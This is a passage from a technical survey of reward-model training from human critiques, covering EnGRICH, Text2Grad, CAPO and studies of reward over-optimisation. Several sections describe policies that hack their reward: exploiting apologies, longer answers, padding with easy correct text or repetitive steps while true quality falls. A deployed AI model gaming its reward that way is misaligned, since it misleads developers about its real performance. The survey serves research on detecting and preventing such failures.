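R-Align gives a reward of 1 only if the verdict is right and a judge model finds that the critique captures the main reasons in a reference critique. Lai and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro to write the reference critiques. For HelpSteer3, Gemini merged the annotators' comments. For the other training data, it had only a preference label, so it wrote its own explanation of why the preferred answer was better. The references written from labels alone may be good explanations, but they aren't evidence of what the annotators were thinking.

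With this reward, 29% of the 14B model's correct verdicts on HelpSteer3 had flawed reasons, compared with 47% after verdict-only training. An 8B policy trained with the R-Align model averaged 61.7 over eight benchmarks, compared with 59.4 for one trained with the verdict-only model and 59.1 for one trained with untrained Qwen3-14B as the reward model. Grading the reasons therefore accounted for 2.3 of the 2.6 points gained by training the reward model.

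Lai and colleagues also compared their reward models' benchmark scores with the average performance of the policies trained with them. On HelpSteer3, the correlation was 0.37 for ordinary accuracy and 0.95 for the share of cases in which both verdict and reasons were right. This suggests that the quality of a reward model's reasons predicts policy performance better than ordinary accuracy does. The evidence is thin, though, because it comes from only about seven reward models, most of them versions of the same two.

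### Learning a checklist from human critiques

All these methods reduce a human critique to one number. *EnGRICH* keeps more of the critique's content by turning it into a rubric, a checklist of one to five points that a good critique of the two answers should make. For example, one point might be that answer B gets a multiplication wrong.

A separate model, Qwen3.7-Max, first writes a rubric from each human critique. A rubric generator then learns to write similar rubrics from the prompt and the two answers alone, so that it can also produce them for the 48,000 training pairs without human critiques. A verifier compares the reward model's critique with the rubric and labels each point:

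- A match means that the critique makes the whole point correctly.
- Missing means that the critique leaves the point out or covers only part of it.
- Incorrect means that the critique contradicts the point, for example by saying that B's multiplication is right.

With $m$ matches, $u$ missing points and $e$ incorrect ones, the score is

$$\text{Keypoint-F1}=\frac{2m}{2m+u+2e}$$

A critique with three matches, one missing point and one incorrect point scores $6/(6+1+2)$, or 0.67. Adding the missing point would raise the score to 0.80, while correcting the incorrect one would raise it to 0.89. Deleting the incorrect statement would raise it to 0.75, because a missing point lowers the score less than an incorrect one.

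The EnGRICH reward doesn't account for anything in a critique that falls outside the rubric, so a critique that covers every point but also invents a fault still scores 1. This is a notable gap because critics often invent faults. RM-NLHF would penalise the invented fault as an unmatched argument, but it would penalise a true extra argument too.

As in RM-NLHF, the score adds to the reward only when the verdict is right. With the weight of 0.5 used in the experiments, the critique above would receive a reward of 1.33.

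### Revising a failed critique

The labels also help when all eight critiques that the reward model writes for a pair reach the wrong verdict. These critiques all score 0, so GRPO has nothing to reinforce. EnGRICH then picks one of them at random and prompts the reward model to revise it. The prompt includes the rubric and the verifier's labels, but not the correct verdict or the fact that the first verdict was wrong.

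If the revised verdict is right, the revision replaces the original. If the revision earns 1.33 and the other seven earn 0, the average reward of the eight is about 0.17. Subtracting that average leaves the revision with +1.17 and each of the others with −0.17. Training makes the revision more likely given only the prompt and answers, because the reward model won't have a rubric when it is used.

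The method accepts a revision whenever its verdict is right, even if its reasons are no better than before. Because there are only two possible verdicts, some revisions may succeed just by switching to the other one. These would get a lower reward than well-reasoned revisions, but still the highest in the group.

### Keeping the rubrics useful

The rubric generator also continues training alongside the reward model. On every pair, it is rewarded for rubrics that score the reward model's critiques with correct verdicts above those with incorrect ones. On pairs with a human critique, it is also rewarded for ranking the critiques within each of these two groups in the same order as the human-derived rubric does.

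An ablation on Gemma3-12B shows how much depends on this. The averages below come from the published scores on seven benchmarks.

| Training of the Gemma3-12B reward model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full EnGRICH | 70.3 |
| Without guided revision | 69.3 |
| Without Keypoint-F1 in the reward | 68.2 |
| Rubrics used only on pairs with human critiques | 67.4 |
| Rubric generator fixed after learning from human critiques | 66.7 |
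| Verdict-only GRPO | 67.4 |

With a fixed rubric generator, the method did slightly worse than verdict-only training, so the generator's initial training on human critiques was not enough by itself. Much of its later training used pairs with only a preference label, from which it in effect learns which points favour the winning answer. The human critiques still seem to matter, because accuracy and critique quality both improved as the researchers increased the number of critiques from zero to 12,000.

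The fourth row also casts some doubt on the claim that mixing the two kinds of reward is harmful, because a similar mixture matched verdict-only training in this experiment.

### Comparing the methods

*EnGRICH* also reran the earlier methods from the same starting models. The table shows average accuracy on the seven benchmarks.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.91 | 63.10 |
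| Imitating human critiques | 61.41 | 65.20 |
| Verdict-only GRPO | 65.93 | 67.44 |
| RC-GRPO | 65.86 | 66.60 |
| RM-NLHF | 66.25 | 67.21 |
| EnGRICH | 69.22 | 70.32 |

RM-NLHF barely differed from verdict-only training, gaining 0.3 points on one model and losing 0.2 on the other. EnGRICH gained about 3 points on both and had the highest score of the six on every benchmark. If these runs are fair, human critiques help very little when used as a single grade and noticeably more when used as a checklist.

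The reruns may not show RM-NLHF at its best. They left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, and this omission weakens the signal from the reasons more than the signal from the verdicts. In the earlier example, where only one of four right verdicts had good reasons, the critique with those reasons would get +0.375 instead of +1.73. In a group with two right and two wrong verdicts, a verdict-only reward would give the right ones +0.5 instead of +1. EnGRICH also trained without the division, but it had guided revision as well. The reruns also used less data and different starting models than the original experiment, where the process reward had added 1.9 points.

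The comparison puts RC-GRPO at an even greater disadvantage, because it can only use pairs with human critiques. It trained on 12,000 pairs, while the verdict-only model trained on all 60,000. On Qwen3-4B, RC-GRPO still came within 0.1 points of the verdict-only model, which suggests that human critiques can make up for many missing labels.

Imitation used the same 12,000 pairs and gave the least reliable results. It lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy by 1.5 points and raised Gemma3-12B's by 2.1. A model can learn to imitate an annotator's writing without learning to notice the same things, and imitation doesn't penalize it when its own critiques lead to a wrong verdict. Grading the model's own critiques avoids this problem.

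EnGRICH improved the reasons as well as the verdicts. With the process reward, 17% of the Gemma model's correct verdicts were based on flawed critiques, compared with 26% without it. GPT-5.5 judged which critiques were flawed by comparing them with human critiques, using the core-argument measure from RM-NLHF.

Each reward model also provided the rewards for training a 4B policy for 100 GRPO steps. On IFEval, which uses programs to check whether answers follow instructions such as length limits, the policy started at 84.8%. It reached 87.1% with EnGRICH but fell to between 83.6% and 84.1% with the other three reward models. On a creative-writing test judged by GPT-5.5, it rose from 15.2% to 21.4% with EnGRICH, 19.7% with RM-NLHF and 19.2% with the verdict-only model. The IFEval result is more convincing because no language model judged it, but the gap is only a few points and the training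 was short.

### How human is the feedback?

All of these methods use a language model to interpret the human critique. In RM-NLHF, GPT-5 mini picks out the core arguments; in RC-GRPO, GPT-5 lists the faults; and in EnGRICH, Qwen3.7-Max writes the rubrics. These models can misread a comment or discard something the annotator cared about. For example, RC-GRPO instructs GPT-5 to drop subjective remarks, but a subjective reaction may be the real reason someone preferred a story.

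This processing can also introduce mistakes. When GPT-5 turned the comments on the Thatcher conversation into a checklist, it wrote that the first answer left the user's false claim unaddressed. But that answer did address it, by saying that the remark was a metaphor and not a claim of hypnosis. Wang, Liu and colleagues inspected 93 of these checklists by hand and found them faithful to the annotators' comments. However, a faithful checklist also preserves the annotators' errors, so a reward model that judged this answer correctly would lose credit for doing so.

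## Turning a critique into rewards for parts of an answer

The methods described so far give the policy only one number for an answer, so a critique that faults one clause makes the whole answer less likely. The policy can learn which clause was bad only from the scores of many answers with and without it. *CriticSearch* (2025) tested this kind of scoring on 20 records of a model searching for information. Of the several ways it compared to score the separate turns, giving every turn the score of the final result agreed least with human ratings.

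Researchers have tried rewarding parts of an answer before. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) introduced Fine-Grained RLHF, which trains a separate reward model for each kind of error that people mark. *Beyond Sparse Rewards* (2024) replaced the people with a language model critic. Text2Grad (ICLR 2026) starts from a free-form critique and works out which words in the answer it applies to.

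### From critique to token rewards

*Text2Grad* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025, a different team from RM-NLHF's) uses GPT-4o as the teacher. GPT-4o reads a prompt and an answer, reasons about the answer's quality, writes a one-paragraph critique, and quotes the phrases it praises or faults. In a summary, it can quote at most two good phrases and two poor ones. For code, it also sees whether the program passed its tests. A script then finds each quoted phrase, or span, in the answer and converts it into the policy's tokens. The researchers removed the 1% to 2.5% of quotes that didn't match the answer. Annotating all three datasets cost about $73.

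Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct then learns to write the same kind of feedback. Its target text $z$ consists of the critique $c$ followed by the list of marked spans $\mathcal{A}(y)$, and the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_R=-\log p_\phi(z\mid x,y),\qquad z=[c;\mathcal{A}(y)]$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $y$ the answer. This is plain imitation, without preference labels or the Bradley-Terry loss. The result is a generative reward model that outputs a critique and a list of spans, with no overall score.

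During reinforcement learning, the reward model critiques each new answer from the policy, and its marks become a reward for each token $t$:

$$\delta_t=\begin{cases}+1 & \text{if the token is in a good span}\\ -1 & \text{if it is in a poor span}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Wang and colleagues define a "natural language gradient" from these rewards:

$$\nabla_{\text{NL}}=\sum_t \delta_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

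Each term multiplies one token's reward by the change to the policy's weights that would make that token more likely. Despite the name, no gradient passes through the critique's text.

The training itself uses PPO, which also takes account of what comes after each token. It adds a KL penalty to each token's reward and calculates an advantage:

$$A_t=\sum_{l\ge 0}(\gamma\lambda)^l\big(r_{t+l}+\gamma V_{t+l+1}-V_{t+l}\big),\qquad r_t=\delta_t+r_t^{\text{KL}}$$

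Here $V_t$ is a second model's forecast of the reward still to come, and $\gamma\lambda$, usually a little below 1, sets how quickly credit fades as it passes back to earlier tokens. Leaving out a term for randomness, the policy then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_t\big[\min\big(\rho_tA_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big)\big]$$

where $\rho_t$ is the token's new probability divided by its old one. The clipping removes any benefit from moving that ratio further than $\epsilon$ from 1 in the rewarded direction.

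### An answer with one wrong clause

Suppose the policy writes "Fleming discovered penicillin in 1928, and it kills viruses." The critique is that the claim about the discovery is right, but penicillin kills bacteria, not viruses. The table treats each word as one token and compares the token rewards with the single score of −1 that GRPO would apply to the whole answer.

| Part of the answer | Mark | Reward for each token | Whole-answer score |
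|---|---|---|---|
| Fleming discovered penicillin in 1928 | Good | +1 | −1 |
| and it | None | 0 | −1 |
| kills viruses | Poor | −1 | −1 |

PPO also counts later rewards, with a discount, toward each word's advantage. With $\gamma\lambda=0.95$, and with the forecasts and KL penalty left out, "Fleming" has an advantage of +3.16 and "viruses" has −1. But "1928" has −0.67, even though it is true and marked as good, because the penalty for the next clause outweighs its own reward. Passing the penalty back makes some sense, since an earlier word can lead the policy into a later mistake. A single score of −1 at the end would still be worse for the true clause, because every word would have a negative advantage, from −0.66 for "Fleming" to −1 for "viruses".

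The token rewards in this example add up to +3 because the true clause is longer than the error. A policy could therefore raise its total reward by adding safe, correct text instead of fixing mistakes. The rewards also leave out the most useful part of the critique, the word "bacteria". Training makes "kills viruses" less likely without showing the policy the correct replacement.

### Results on summaries, code and general questions

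Wang and colleagues trained 8B Llama policies on three tasks. For summarization, the policies summarized Reddit posts from the larger study by Scheurer and colleagues, and ROUGE-L measures how much these summaries overlap with human-written ones. The code column averages the share of problems solved on four tests. In AlpacaEval, a judge model compares the policies' answers to general requests with a reference model's.

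| Training | Summaries (ROUGE-L) | Code (%) | AlpacaEval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference or reward training | 0.195 | 61.1 | 22.6 |
| DPO (trains directly on preference labels) | 0.224 | 61.0 | 32.6 |
| PPO with a whole-answer score | 0.262 | 62.5 | 32.4 |
| PPO with a score for each sentence or code block | 0.254 | 60.3 | – |
| Text2Grad without critiques | 0.275 | 59.2 | 28.6 |
| Text2Grad | 0.291 | 66.1 | 34.7 |

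Text2Grad did best on all three, and it also beat PPO and DPO on every measure when Wang and colleagues repeated the tests with Mistral-7B. But its gains over PPO are smaller than the paper's text suggests. The text reports a 6.7-point ROUGE-L lead over PPO, but that is the lead over DPO, and the lead over PPO is 2.9 points. It also reports a 3.6-point gain on the coding test HumanEval+, but the published scores differ by 0.6 points, or one problem out of 164. Training steps took about 10% longer than with PPO, though Text2Grad converged 22% faster on summaries.

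It isn't clear how much of the gain comes from knowing where the faults are. The PPO reward model learned from preference labels, which for code came from running tests, while Text2Grad's learned from GPT-4o's feedback. None of the baselines turned that feedback into a single score per answer, which would have isolated the effect of location.

Finer rewards don't help by themselves. In the fourth row of the table, GPT-4o labelled each sentence or code block as right or wrong, and the policy did worse than with a whole-answer score. Text2Grad labels phrases, which cover about 30% of the tokens in the summaries. When Wang and colleagues labelled individual tokens instead, about 70% got a label, many of them function words, and ROUGE-L was only 0.196. Changing how the reward was spread within a phrase also removed Text2Grad's advantage over PPO. ROUGE-L fell to 0.237 with more weight on nouns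 and verbs, and to 0.253 with more weight on the start of the phrase.

The version without critiques had GPT-4o mark phrases without first reasoning or writing a critique. On summaries it still beat PPO, but on code it did worse than the model with no reward training. This ablation changes two things at once, because GPT-4o may choose worse phrases without reasoning, and the reward model no longer writes a critique before marking an answer. Keeping the original marks and dropping only the critique text would separate the two. The benefit of critiques may also depend on the task. *Large Language Models as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) found that asking models to mark errors without explaining them made little difference.

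### How accurate are the marks?

Wang and colleagues had three people check 100 examples from each dataset. The checkers accepted 94% of the reward model's annotations on code, 86% on summaries and 82% on general questions. But people who check only a model's annotations can easily overlook anything it should have marked but didn't.

The reward model does less well when its marks are compared with GPT-4o's. Precision is the share of tokens the reward model marked poor that GPT-4o had also marked poor, and recall is the share of tokens GPT-4o marked poor that the reward model also marked poor.

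| Task | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 84% | 71% |
| Summaries | 58% | 43% |
| General questions | 46% | 22% |

Wang and colleagues argue that precision matters more than recall, because a missed token only weakens the update, while a wrong sign pushes the policy in the wrong direction. This argument is reasonable, but on general questions more than half of the penalties fell on tokens that GPT-4o had labeled good or neutral.

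Some of the disagreement is unavoidable, because people don't mark the same words either. In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026), human annotators' error spans overlapped with an F1 score of at most 0.51, and models mostly agreed with people even less. Wu and colleagues also found little agreement on the exact boundaries of an error, but reasonably high agreement on whether a sentence contained a false statement, so they gave their factual accuracy reward to whole sentences. Text2Grad marks smaller parts of an answer, perhaps smaller than annotators can mark reliably.

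The choice of teacher mattered surprisingly little on summaries. ROUGE-L was 0.286 with human feedback and 0.291 with GPT-4o's. Wang and colleagues didn't repeat the comparison on the other tasks or with a weak model as the teacher. In *CriticSearch*, however, a larger critique model led to a better policy.

### Missing content has no span

The example critique in *Text2Grad* faults a summary for leaving out a character's worry that a manuscript may be rejected. An omission has no words to mark, so the spans marked as poor are "first time author" and "finding a good editor", which the critique doesn't mention. GPT-4o's instructions allow this, since a phrase counts as poor if more important content could replace it. That is defensible in a short summary, where adding one detail may require cutting another. In an answer with no length limit, it would penalise true statements for an omission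 elsewhere.

A model may also fail to notice the omission. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, gave model judges pairs of clinical notes that differed by one error. Across eight judge designs, the judges scored the flawed note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was added or altered content, but in only 50% to 63% when it was a missing fact, where guessing would give 50%. Judges did better when they first listed the facts in the consultation and then looked for each one in the note, but the better of two such methods still flagged only 37% of the notes with omissions. Fox and colleagues cite an earlier study in which physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors, so human critiques may be more useful for catching omissions.

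Wu and colleagues handled omissions with a separate completeness reward for the whole answer. When they removed it, the policy's answers stayed concise and factual but left out relevant information. Text2Grad has no whole-answer reward that could handle omissions.

### Other ways to assign the credit

A whole-answer score can also stop a policy from collecting token rewards with easy text. Xie, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *CAPO*, trained policies on mathematics problems, using a larger model's critiques to find the wrong steps. The reward for each token is

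$$R_t=W_{\text{whole}}\,r-W_{\text{process}}\,\mathbb{1}[t\text{ is in a wrong step}]$$

where $r$ is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. With weights of 2 and 1, a token in a wrong step gets 1 if the final answer is correct and −1 if it isn't. Tokens in sound steps get 2 or 0. A 7B policy averaged 34.8% on four mathematics tests, compared with 31.2% for GRPO with the final-answer reward alone. But when the penalty for wrong steps was too large, the policy wrote long strings of simple, correct steps. Its reward per token rose while its accuracy fell.

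Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, did without span labels and a reward model. A critic with access to a reference solution copies the correct steps of the policy's answer and rewrites the wrong ones. The starting version of the policy then rereads the original answer with this critique in its prompt. In the simplest form of the method, where the same model plays both roles, the credit for each token is

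$$A_t=\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,c,y_{<t})-\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

which is positive if the critique makes the token more likely. Training also moves the policy towards whatever the critique makes more likely in the token's place, so in the penicillin example it could learn "bacteria" directly. On 30 held-out mathematics problems, the policy got 35.8% of its attempts right, compared with 19.7% for GRPO. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because Kara and Ersoy chose the best checkpoint using the same 30 problems.

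The method depends heavily on how the critique is worded. It penalised correct tokens when the critic wrote only that a step was correct, without copying it. When an attempt was hopeless, the critic wrote a whole new solution, so the signal was no longer concentrated on particular errors. *CoCA* (2026) uses a similar comparison for checklists, giving more of each criterion's credit to the tokens that criterion affects most.

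### Marks on answers the reward model hasn't seen

Wang and colleagues train Text2Grad's reward model once and then freeze it. For code, it was trained on programs by GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, so the Llama policy's programs were outside its training data from the start. The marks could become even less accurate as the policy changes during training, but all the accuracy figures come from annotated datasets, not from answers written late in training.

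The policies improved on unit tests and other outside measures, so the marks must have stayed useful for all four passes through the data. The published training curves for code and general questions show only the proxy reward, so they don't show whether over-optimisation had begun. Having GPT-4o mark a sample of answers from late in training would have shown how far the reward model's accuracy had fallen, for less than half a cent per answer.

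## Why a reward model fails as the policy changes

Most of the reward models described so far, including Text2Grad's, stay fixed while the policy trains. They learned from answers that a model, often the starting policy, wrote before reinforcement learning began. As the policy drifts, they therefore score more and more answers of kinds that no teacher has criticised, even when there is no critique mismatch.

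### How training favours overrated answers

Training makes an answer more likely when its proxy reward is high, whether the answer is good or the reward model overrates it. Overrated answers therefore become more common. If the policy drifted at random instead, the reward model would overrate some of the new answers and underrate others, and the errors would partly cancel.

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies, which the policy then exploited. If the starting policy rarely made needless apologies, a teacher reading its answers would have had few chances to object to them.

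A small scoring error can have a large effect. Suppose training maximises the proxy reward $r$ minus a KL penalty with weight $\beta$ for moving away from the starting policy $\pi_0$. The best policy under that objective is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

*How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) calls this shift an exponential tilting of the starting policy. Suppose the starting policy gives a certain kind of bad answer once in 10,000 tries, and the reward model scores all other answers equally and this one a point higher. With $\beta=0.1$, the formula multiplies the bad answer's weight by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, so it makes up 69% of the best policy's output. A teacher who had criticised 5,000 of the starting policy's answers would probably not have seen a bad answer of this kind.

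Real training may stop long before it reaches that policy. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) proves for a simplified policy that scoring errors on very rare answers hardly affect a limited amount of training. The guarantee weakens exponentially as training gets longer. This may be one reason a flawed reward model can work well for the first few hundred steps.

Critiques could slow a reward model's failure as the policy changes. If a critique teaches the reward model to check a history answer for accuracy instead of counting the causes listed, that rule still applies when the policy writes new kinds of answers. But the teacher that writes the critiques can only point out faults in the answers it reads, so the reward model may still miss faults that first appear later.

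### The rise and fall of the expert reward

In 2022, Gao and colleagues measured how far a policy can move before it gets worse. They used a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters to label pairs of answers from the starting policy, then trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of those pairs. As the policy moved further from its starting point, the gold score rose and then fell, both with reinforcement learning and with best-of-N sampling.

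For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the curve

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\text{KL}}$$

where KL is the divergence from the starting policy and the starting score is zero. The curve peaks at $d=e^{a/b-1}$. Larger proxies had a smaller $b$ and almost the same $a$, so they allowed the policy to move further and reach a higher peak. If $a/b$ rises from 2 to 3, for example, the peak moves from a distance of 2.7 to 7.4. More labels also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

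Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall in the gold score. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance. An answer that scores two points higher on the proxy then scores one point higher on the gold score on average, so selecting for the proxy score still raises the gold score. For the gold score to fall, the relation between the two scores has to change as the policy changes. Gao and colleagues give answer length as an example. If longer answers are always better in the training data, the proxy learns to reward length and keeps rewarding it after extra length stops helping.

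The usual precaution is the KL penalty. In these experiments it worked like stopping training early. The policy moved less from its starting point, but at any given distance its gold score was no better than without the penalty. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. They also note that their design leaves out the error that arises when human judges prefer answers that only appear to be what they want.

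### When a training step raises the expert reward

Christine Ye and Joe Benton derive a condition for when training on the proxy helps. Let $R_{\text{exp}}(x,y)$ be the expert's score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$. If a training step changes the probability of each answer by $\Delta\pi(y\mid x)$, the average expert reward changes by

$$\Delta J_{\text{exp}}=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_y \Delta\pi(y\mid x)\,R_{\text{exp}}(x,y)\Big]$$

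The proxy advantage $A_{\text{pr}}$ is an answer's proxy score minus the average for its group. Assume that a step with small size $\eta$ changes each answer's probability in proportion to that probability and to its proxy advantage:

$$\Delta\pi(y\mid x)\approx\eta\,\pi(y\mid x)\,A_{\text{pr}}(x,y)$$

Putting this into the first equation gives

$$\Delta J_{\text{exp}}\approx\eta\,\mathbb{E}\big[R_{\text{exp}}\,A_{\text{pr}}\big]$$

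The proxy advantages for a prompt average zero, so subtracting the prompt's average from the expert scores doesn't change the result. The expert reward therefore rises if the average product of the expert and proxy advantages is positive, and falls if it is negative.

The table shows this calculation for two groups of four answers, one from early in training and one from late. Both groups have the same proxy advantages.

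| Answer | Proxy advantage | Expert advantage, early | Product, early | Expert advantage, late | Product, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | +1 | +2 | +2 | −1 | −1 |
| Second | +1 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| Third | −1 | −1 | +1 | +2 | −2 |
| Fourth | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Average | 0 | 0 | +1 | 0 | −1.5 |

If all four answers start with a probability of 25% and $\eta$ is 0.1, the step raises the first two to 27.5% and lowers the other two to 22.5%. The expert reward rises by 0.1 in the early group and falls by 0.15 in the late group.

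The proxy reward rises by 0.1 in both groups. Its change is $\eta$ times the average of $A_{\text{pr}}^2$, which can't be negative. A developer who watches only the proxy reward would see no difference between the two steps.

Christine Ye and Joe Benton track the correlation between the two sets of advantages, which is 0.82 in the early group and −0.95 in the late one. In their training runs, the correlation fell as the policy trained, and fell faster with proxies that were easier to over-optimise against. Measuring it cleanly takes on the order of 1,000 answers graded by the expert.

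The condition is too optimistic in practice. In a comparison of predicted and actual changes, the first-order estimate mostly predicted gains even while the expert reward was falling. One possible reason is that the reward rises gradually but can collapse suddenly when the text is incoherent, invented or overlong. A positive correlation is therefore a hopeful sign but doesn't guarantee that the next few hundred steps will help.

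### Why static accuracy is a poor guide

The first-order condition depends on which answers the policy currently gives and on the size of the proxy's errors, and static accuracy measures neither. For example, an expert might score ten answers from 0 to 9, while two proxies agree with the expert except on the worst answer, which one scores 10 and the other 30. Both proxies rank 36 of the 45 pairs correctly, an accuracy of 80%. But the average product of the advantages is +3.75 for the first proxy and −5.25 for the second, so training raises the expert reward with the first and lowers it with the second.

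This may also explain why Malik and colleagues found that benchmark accuracy predicted best-of-16 results much better than it predicted reinforcement learning results. Best-of-16 sampling picks from the starting policy's own answers, so the reward model scores few new kinds of answers.

Some errors in the proxy reward even help training. Shang and colleagues show that a policy can get stuck on mediocre answers because it gives them so often. In the simplest version of their model, training raises an answer's logit (its score before conversion to a probability) at a rate equal to the answer's probability times its advantage. Suppose a policy gives a mediocre answer with reward 0.5 on 60% of tries, an excellent answer with reward 1 on 1%, and answers with reward 0 otherwise. The average reward is 0.31, so the logit rises at a rate of $0.6\times0.19=0.114$ for the mediocre answer and $0.01\times0.69=0.007$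 for the excellent one. If the proxy wrongly scores the mediocre answer 0, the average falls to 0.01, the mediocre answer's rate becomes slightly negative, and the excellent answer's rate rises to about 0.010. A ranking test that compared the mediocre answer with a worthless one would count the proxy's score as an error.

Shang and colleagues used this analysis to design accuracy measures that give more weight to harmful errors. These measures usually predicted a trained policy's performance better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

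Lai and colleagues compared two generative reward models, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, that were within 0.6 points of each other on three benchmarks. They used each one to train the same 8B policy, and the proxy reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy's average score on outside tests kept improving with Qwen3-14B but collapsed with RRM-32B. On HelpSteer3, 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts rested on flawed reasons, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. Lai and colleagues think the policy learned to exploit the surface features that RRM-32B relied on. This explanation is plausible, but the two models also differ in other ways.

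*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) also reports that a reward model with a higher RewardBench score didn't necessarily produce a better policy, and that the reward model's vulnerability to reward hacking mattered more. The policy tended to raise its reward by writing longer answers when trained with a 7B reward model, while answer lengths stayed much more stable with a 72B one.

### Judges that reason before the verdict

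Generative reward models that reason first might be expected to cope better with unfamiliar answers. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, compared them with judges that output only a verdict. The task was creative writing, and the experiment had four steps:

1. They trained Qwen3-32B on 21,000 pairs of human-written Reddit stories to predict which story had won more votes. This model became the reference judge, in place of a human expert. It outputs only a verdict, and it agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs.
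2. The reference judge labelled about 21,800 pairs of stories, and Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters learned to predict its labels. Some learned by supervised fine-tuning to output a verdict immediately. Others learned by GRPO to reason first, with a reward for reaching the right verdict.
3. Each of these smaller judges trained a policy using online DPO. The policy writes two new stories for a prompt, the judge picks one, and the update makes the policy favour stories like the winner.
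4. Every ten steps, Raychev and colleagues saved stories from the policy. The reference judge compared stories from different policies and stages, and the results gave each stage an Elo rating, as in chess.

The reasoning judges had higher static accuracy at every size, but they usually trained worse policies than the verdict-only judges did. The table shows the best rating reached with a verdict-only judge minus the best reached with a reasoning judge of the same size.

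| Policy size | Judge size | Lead with the verdict-only judge (Elo) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | +113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | +41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | +145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | +135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | +41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | +269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | +302 | 158 to 573 |

The verdict-only judges led in seven of the eight settings, and in five of those the interval for the lead excludes zero. The average lead was 126 points, which corresponds to winning about 67% of comparisons. The intervals cover uncertainty in the ratings but not variation between training runs.

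The policies trained with reasoning judges also declined more after their peak, by an average of 130 points compared with 60 for the other policies. In a separate comparison, a 4B policy trained with a 4B reasoning judge showed clear over-optimisation. Between steps 320 and 460, that judge's rating of the policy rose from 1,808 to 1,972, while the reference judge's rating fell from 803 to 502.

Training a judge for longer didn't always produce a better policy. Raychev and colleagues tested 4B reasoning judges saved at different points in training. The judge saved after 250 steps trained a better policy than the one saved after 300 steps, even though its static accuracy was lower (79.2% versus 82.3%).

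None of this shows that reasoning makes a judge worse, because the two kinds of judge also differ in training method. One was trained with supervised fine-tuning and the other with GRPO. Either the reasoning or the training method could have caused the gap. Raychev and colleagues say this and describe the study as a comparison of two practical procedures.

The reference judge is another problem. Like the judges that came out ahead, it is a Qwen3 model trained by supervised fine-tuning to give only verdicts, so it may share their preferences. It was also trained on human-written stories, and nobody checked its verdicts on stories from late in a policy's training. With the 4B policy and the 4B verdict-only judge, 94% of the policy's stories at its peak began with the same line, and the reference judge still rated them highly. A larger Qwen3 model compared stories from two of the settings and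 preferred those from the verdict-only side in 42 of 80 cases, close to an even split.

The study also provides little evidence about critiques. Training rewarded the reasoning judges only for their verdicts and never compared their reasons with a critique from a person or a stronger model. Lai and colleagues found that rewarding only the verdict can even make the reasons worse. Raychev and colleagues did train a 4B judge to imitate the reasoning of Qwen3-32B, but its static accuracy reached only 64.7%, against 83.2% with GRPO, so they used GRPO for the judges that trained policies. How a judge trained on good critiques would have done in this comparison is an open question.

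### Reweighting the old labels

Since the trouble comes from judging new answers with a model fitted to old ones, a cheap remedy is to refit it with more weight on the old answers that resemble the new. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, do this without collecting any new labels. They pause the policy's training, retrain the reward model on the original pairs, and multiply each pair's loss by

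$$w=\frac{\pi_{\text{now}}(y_+\mid x)\;\pi_{\text{now}}(y_-\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_+\mid x)\;\pi_0(y_-\mid x)}$$

where $y_+$ and $y_-$ are the chosen and rejected answers, $\pi_{\text{now}}$ is the current policy and $\pi_0$ is the starting policy. If the current policy is three times as likely to give the chosen answer and twice as likely to give the rejected one, the pair counts six times as much. If it is half as likely to give each, the pair counts a quarter as much.

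Reweighting helps when the reward model is too simple to be accurate everywhere. An unweighted model uses its limited capacity to fit the answers that were common at the start, and Ackermann and colleagues show that even unlimited labels on such answers might not lead to the best policy. In their toy problem, a tiny reward model can fit only part of a two-dimensional landscape. Ordinary training stalls, while reweighting twice brings the policy close to the best solution.

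They then trained language models, using an 8B reward model instead of human judges to label the pairs and test the policies. The table shows how often the policy's answer beat a reference answer.

| Task and policy | Ordinary reinforcement learning | With two rounds of reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 75.4% |
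| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Short chatbot requests, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 24.5% |
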